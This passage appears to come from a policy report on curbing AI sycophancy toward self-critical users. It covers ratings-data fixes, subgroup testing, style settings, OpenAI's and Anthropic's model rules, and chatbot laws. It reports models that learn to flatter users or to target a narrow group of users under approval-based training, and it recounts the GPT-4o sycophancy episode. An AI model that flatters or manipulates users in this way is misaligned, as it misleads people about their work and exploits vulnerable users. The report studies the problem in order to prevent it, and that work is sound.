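Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing the ratings data. Developers could recruit more representative raters, check for examples that reward agreement users shouldn't receive, and give those examples less weight in training. They would have to check each dataset separately, because a correction designed for one could be wrong for another. When a mistake could do more harm, raters' preference for agreeable replies rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

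Their paper doesn't test whether a model trained on rebalanced data flatters less. Rebalancing also adjusts data pooled across people, so it would do little about a reward model fitted to one person's clicks.

### Test on the people most at risk

Experiments by Williams and colleagues with simulated users showed that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. Developers therefore need separate results for groups the assistant might treat worse.

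The number of vulnerable users tested also matters. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 randomly chosen users, of whom 20 (2%) belong to a vulnerable group. If none of those 20 receives a harmful reply, the true rate of harm in the group could still be as high as 14%, using a 95% confidence limit. Testing 1,000 people from the group and finding no harm would lower that limit to 0.3%.

The most useful test for flattery would have the assistant assess the same essay for a user described as confident, a user described as self-critical and a user with no description. The developer would then compare the faults it mentioned to each. Differences in tone would be acceptable, but the assistant would fail if it told the self-critical user about fewer faults, or about faults that don't exist.

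This test is easy to run because it can use written profiles, but real people may show that they are self-critical in ways the profile writer didn't imagine. It would also miss groups that nobody thought to define. In the simulation, for example, the model learned to target users who liked red, a group no auditor would have thought to test separately. Gârbacea recommends regular demographic audits, which could find differences by age or country but might miss differences related to self-esteem.

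### Let users choose the style

Settings let users see and reverse an assistant's adaptations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT users have been able to choose a base style and tone and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use since at least January 2026.

Many people will choose a flattering assistant if given the option. In the choice experiment, just over half of participants preferred the affirming assistant, even though the researchers had given all three assistants identical instructions about tone. Those participants weren't simply choosing a friendlier tone, so a setting that made an assistant warmer without changing its judgments might disappoint some of them.

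People may want different support from an AI when they think about it in advance than when they are talking to one. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want on a personal problem. They wanted much more emotional support (0.77 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI, but about as much practical advice from either. When 391 other people talked to an assistant, the affirming assistant scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support and recognition, but not on practical advice.

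The results suggest that a choice made before the conversation might differ from one made just after a pleasant reply. They don't prove that anyone changed their mind, because these were different people answering different questions. Gârbacea makes a related point about "meta-preferences", or preferences about one's own preferences. A student may enjoy praise and still want someone to criticize their essays.

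A developer could ask about style when a user sets up the assistant, and name the settings honestly. Users can tell what "gentle wording" will change, while "supportive" could mean either kindness or agreement. A request for brutal comments could apply only to the current draft unless the user chose to save that preference, so that the assistant wouldn't be brutal in a later conversation about a failed exam.

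An assistant has less reason to override a request for praise when nothing depends on its assessment of the work. Someone who writes a birthday poem for fun and asks only for compliments knows the response won't be an evaluation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", and forbids white lies meant to make someone feel better. In one example, a user shares an unconventional haiku, and OpenAI rejects a reply that praises the poem without mentioning that it departs from the usual 5-7-5 syllables.

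Another example is closer to the problem of self-critical users. A user says that a definition of the electoral college seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects both a reply that calls the definition perfect and one that echoes the user's complaint by calling it lacking. The definition isn't the user's own work, but the same reasoning would stop an assistant from calling an essay terrible just because its author did.

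OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is a default that users can change by explicit request. "Guidelines" have less authority, and the assistant may set them aside because of context or the user's history. So a student may ask ChatGPT for pure praise, but ChatGPT isn't supposed to infer from past conversations that the student wants it. OpenAI also promises that personalization in its consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level. It is less clear how this applies to a saved instruction such as "always be positive about my writing", because that is both an explicit request and a form of personalization.

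OpenAI treats emotional dependence more strictly. A section added in October 2025 discourages language that could isolate users or make them rely emotionally on the assistant, and users cannot switch it off. This leaves a gap, because flattery that a user requests could contribute to the dependence OpenAI discourages.

OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a user's request for a "roast" generally outranks the default against abusive language. It also says it wants to optimize for users' benefit rather than for revenue or time spent that does them no good. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant when a user begins with "since I'm useless at this".

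In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who wants working code doesn't have to learn to program. Users may also ask for blunt or harsh feedback. Asking what users would endorse on reflection is a sensible alternative to counting clicks, but Claude has to guess the answer, and a self-critical person might endorse too much criticism.

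Written rules against sycophancy don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, cites the GPT-4o episode, which happened even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that its models' overall compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That score covers every kind of behaviour, so a model could improve on it while flattering users as much as before.

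### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning the exploitation of susceptible users. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so even unintentionally, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

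Low self-esteem alone doesn't appear to qualify. It isn't a disability, although long-lasting depression that impairs someone's life could be one. It also isn't obviously a "social situation". The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude loneliness from that category because anyone can experience it, and the same reasoning could apply to self-doubt. A chatbot that exploited teenagers' insecurity might still fall under the ban because of their age.

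Article 5 separately prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is, if they seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. This ban could protect a self-critical adult, but it too requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. A depressed user whom a chatbot talks out of treatment might have suffered such harm, but a student who hands in a weak essay after a chatbot calls it "superb" has not.

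American laws on companion chatbots mostly address dangers other than flattery. New York's law, in force since November 2025, and California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot isn't human. California also requires operators to give users they know are minors regular reminders to take a break. Neither law limits how much a chatbot may praise or agree with an adult.

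Some legislators have tried to directly regulate how chatbots validate children. California's AB 1064, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have kept children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026) targets manipulative techniques in chatbots for minors, including excessive praise designed to create emotional attachment or prolong use.

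A rule against excessive praise would be hard to enforce. Even trained annotators disagree about when praise becomes excessive. Training on approval can also produce flattery that nobody planned, so a company could truthfully say that it never designed its chatbot to flatter.

### Protecting people without profiling them

To give vulnerable users special treatment, an assistant has to know who they are, and the same information could be used to exploit them. If an assistant scores users for low self-esteem so that it can choose its praise carefully, a sales system could use those scores to decide whom to compliment.

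Protecting users can easily lead to profiling them, as age-based rules show. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. To apply such rules, a company has to know or guess who is a teenager, and SQ Magazine reports that the safeguards arrived alongside technology that predicts users' ages. A user wrongly labeled as insecure could not disprove the label with a document, as an adult mistaken for a teenager can.

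Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further. They proposed that providers of human-like chatbots assess users' emotions and dependence on the service so that the providers could intervene. This might help some people in serious trouble, but companies would have to monitor everyone else's emotions too.

Profiling would also miss most of the people it was meant to protect. The system in the earlier calculation, which flagged a tenth of users from their ordinary chats, would find only about 18% of those in the lowest tenth for self-esteem. An assistant that gave everyone an honest verdict, specific praise and no invented faults would reach all of them without profiling anyone.

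An assistant can't always treat people the same way, because someone who writes about suicide needs a different reply from someone asking about commas. It has to recognize that difference from the conversation, but it can respond to what a person has just written without keeping a permanent record of their weaknesses. Where storage is useful, Gârbacea recommends letting users view, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, including its inferences. Seeing "low self-esteem" in such a list could be hurtful, which is another reason not to infer it.

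Developers still need to know how their assistants treat self-critical people, and they can learn this from volunteers. If about 10,000 people agreed to complete a short self-esteem questionnaire, developers could run a separate test with the 1,000 who scored lowest. They would learn whether those volunteers receive worse feedback, and could keep the scores away from the assistant that millions of others use. The test could miss some of the most withdrawn users, because they might never answer such a questionnaire.
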